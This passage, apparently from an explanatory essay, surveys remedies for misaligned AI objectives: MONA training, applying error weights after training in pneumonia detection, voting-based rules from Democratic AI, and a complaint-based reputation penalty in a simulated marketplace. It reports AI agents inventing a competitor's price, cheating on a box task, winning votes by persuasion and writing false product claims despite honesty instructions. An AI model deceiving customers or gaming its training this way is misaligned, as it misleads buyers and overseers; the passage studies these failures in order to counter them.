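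MONA does not prevent misconduct that takes a single step. In the vending machine simulation, an agent needed only one email to invent a competitor's price, so an overseer would have to notice the lie and disapprove of it. MONA doesn't guarantee against longer schemes either. It removes the incentive for them from this stage of training, but a model may have learned them elsewhere. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend it for the systems of early 2025, which they considered weak enough for monitoring to be the better option.

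Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tested MONA with an imperfect overseer. In the original data for the box task, the agent cheated in 91.5 per cent of cases after ordinary training. With MONA and a perfect overseer, it never cheated and did the task as intended in 99.9 per cent of cases. Heath replaced the perfect overseer with one that had learned to recognise good behaviour from examples. The best agent still never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time. Training lasted at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, so this agent may not have learned enough to cheat.

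### Weighing errors after training

Even correct trade-offs can do harm if designers apply them at the wrong stage. *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) examines software for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays. Missing a case is much worse than raising a false alarm, so a designer might train the software to treat a miss as 99 times as bad as a false alarm. The paper compares this with training the software on unweighted errors and applying the factor of 99 to its predictions afterwards.

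Applying the weights afterwards worked better. It lowered the weighted error by 7 per cent on average and raised a measure of the resulting diagnoses' usefulness by about 6 per cent. The weighted error also fell for three other chest conditions and in two image-recognition tasks, although the final decisions often improved little or not at all.

Autor and colleagues explain this by separating two things that training rewards, which are learning to read the X-ray and choosing what to report. If the true chance of pneumonia is q, software trained with the weights does best to report

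99q ÷ (99q + 1 − q).

That is 92 per cent for a patient with a 10 per cent chance and 99 per cent for a patient with a 50 per cent chance. The software would report nearly the same figure for two very different patients, so it gains little by learning to tell them apart.

The weights still matter, because unweighted predictions without the later adjustment did worse than weighted training. The hospital software that predicted cost should therefore predict a more suitable outcome, such as illness, and priorities between patients should be set afterwards. This is easy when software makes a prediction and somebody else acts on it, but harder for an agent that learns to act directly, because its predictions and decisions may not be separate.

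### Letting people vote on the rule

Designers can also let the people affected choose the trade-offs. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Raphael Koster and colleagues had people play an investment game in small groups. Players started with unequal sums and decided how much to put into a shared fund, which grew before a rule divided it among them. The researchers trained an AI system to find a rule that players would vote for, using simulated players that imitated real ones.

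The resulting rule partly compensated for the unequal start and gave less to people who contributed only a small share of what they had. A majority of real players preferred it to several standard alternatives, including equal shares for everyone. Unlike willingness to pay, a vote doesn't count for more if the voter is rich.

A vote is still a proxy, and it can fail a minority badly. The clinic's £1 million could pay for either 40,000 walk-in visits or a year of care for 2,000 diabetic patients. If everyone votes for the service they use, the diabetic patients lose, as they did when the measure was patients per pound. People outside the group get no vote. A system that seeks votes may also learn to win them by persuasion, as El and Zou's models did.

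In a later study, published in 2025, Koster and colleagues trained a system to maximise players' total return instead of their votes. The system gave players resources that they could keep or partly put back into a common pool. It learned to give more when the pool was full, and to give less for a while to players who kept too much. The total return was larger, and shared more equally, than under the standard rules. The researchers then wrote a simpler, similar rule that they could explain, and players liked it better.

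Both studies involved games with small stakes and clear rules. Participants could see within minutes how each rule affected them, whereas people voting on hospital budgets or liver transplants cannot.

### Making lies cost sales

When many companies run their own agents, nobody can rewrite all of the objectives, but a marketplace can change what is profitable. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, simulated a marketplace where four language models wrote product listings. Under pressure to beat their rivals, the models added claims, 63 to 80 per cent of which were false, despite instructions to be honest. GPT-5.4's obedience to an instruction not to collude may therefore be a poor guide to whether other models will obey an instruction to be honest, though the four models in this study were older.

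The marketplace could not check whether a product was really waterproof, so it relied on complaints. If D is a seller's complaint rate and r its reputation on a scale from 0 to 1, the seller's reputation falls in each round by

c(1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ),

before a small natural recovery. The allowance τ, about 0.075, forgives complaints that satisfied customers make by mistake. The term λr makes the penalty up to 4.6 times as severe for trusted sellers, whose claims buyers check less carefully. A lower reputation means fewer sales.

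Honest sellers kept all their sales under this rule, compared with 91 per cent under a flat penalty with no allowance. Buyers benefited because dishonest sellers lost business, but the penalty alone barely changed how much the agents lied. They became more honest only when software added a short note to their prompt after each fall in reputation, suggesting that they reconsider whatever they had just changed. When the note stayed in the prompt, false claims fell by 57 to 62 percentage points for two open models and by 17 to 34 points for two closed ones. Explaining in every round the link between lies and sales worked much less well.

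So the agents did not respond to the incentive as an economist would expect, and the remedy also depended on a note in the sellers' own software, which a marketplace may not control. A seller has some reason to add such a note, since a better reputation brings more sales, but it could also look for lies that stay below the allowance. Yang and colleagues calculate that even a perfectly strategic liar could do little harm this way while complaints are reliable. If mistaken complaints became four times as common, the harm would rise from 0.023 to 0.125 on their scale, where 1 means every buyer is misled.

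The rule fails altogether when complaints no longer distinguish liars from honest sellers. Someone who buys a shirt labelled organic may never discover that it isn't, and so never complain. Price cartels would be just as hard to catch this way, because a buyer who pays $3 for a bottle of water can't tell whether the sellers agreed on the price.
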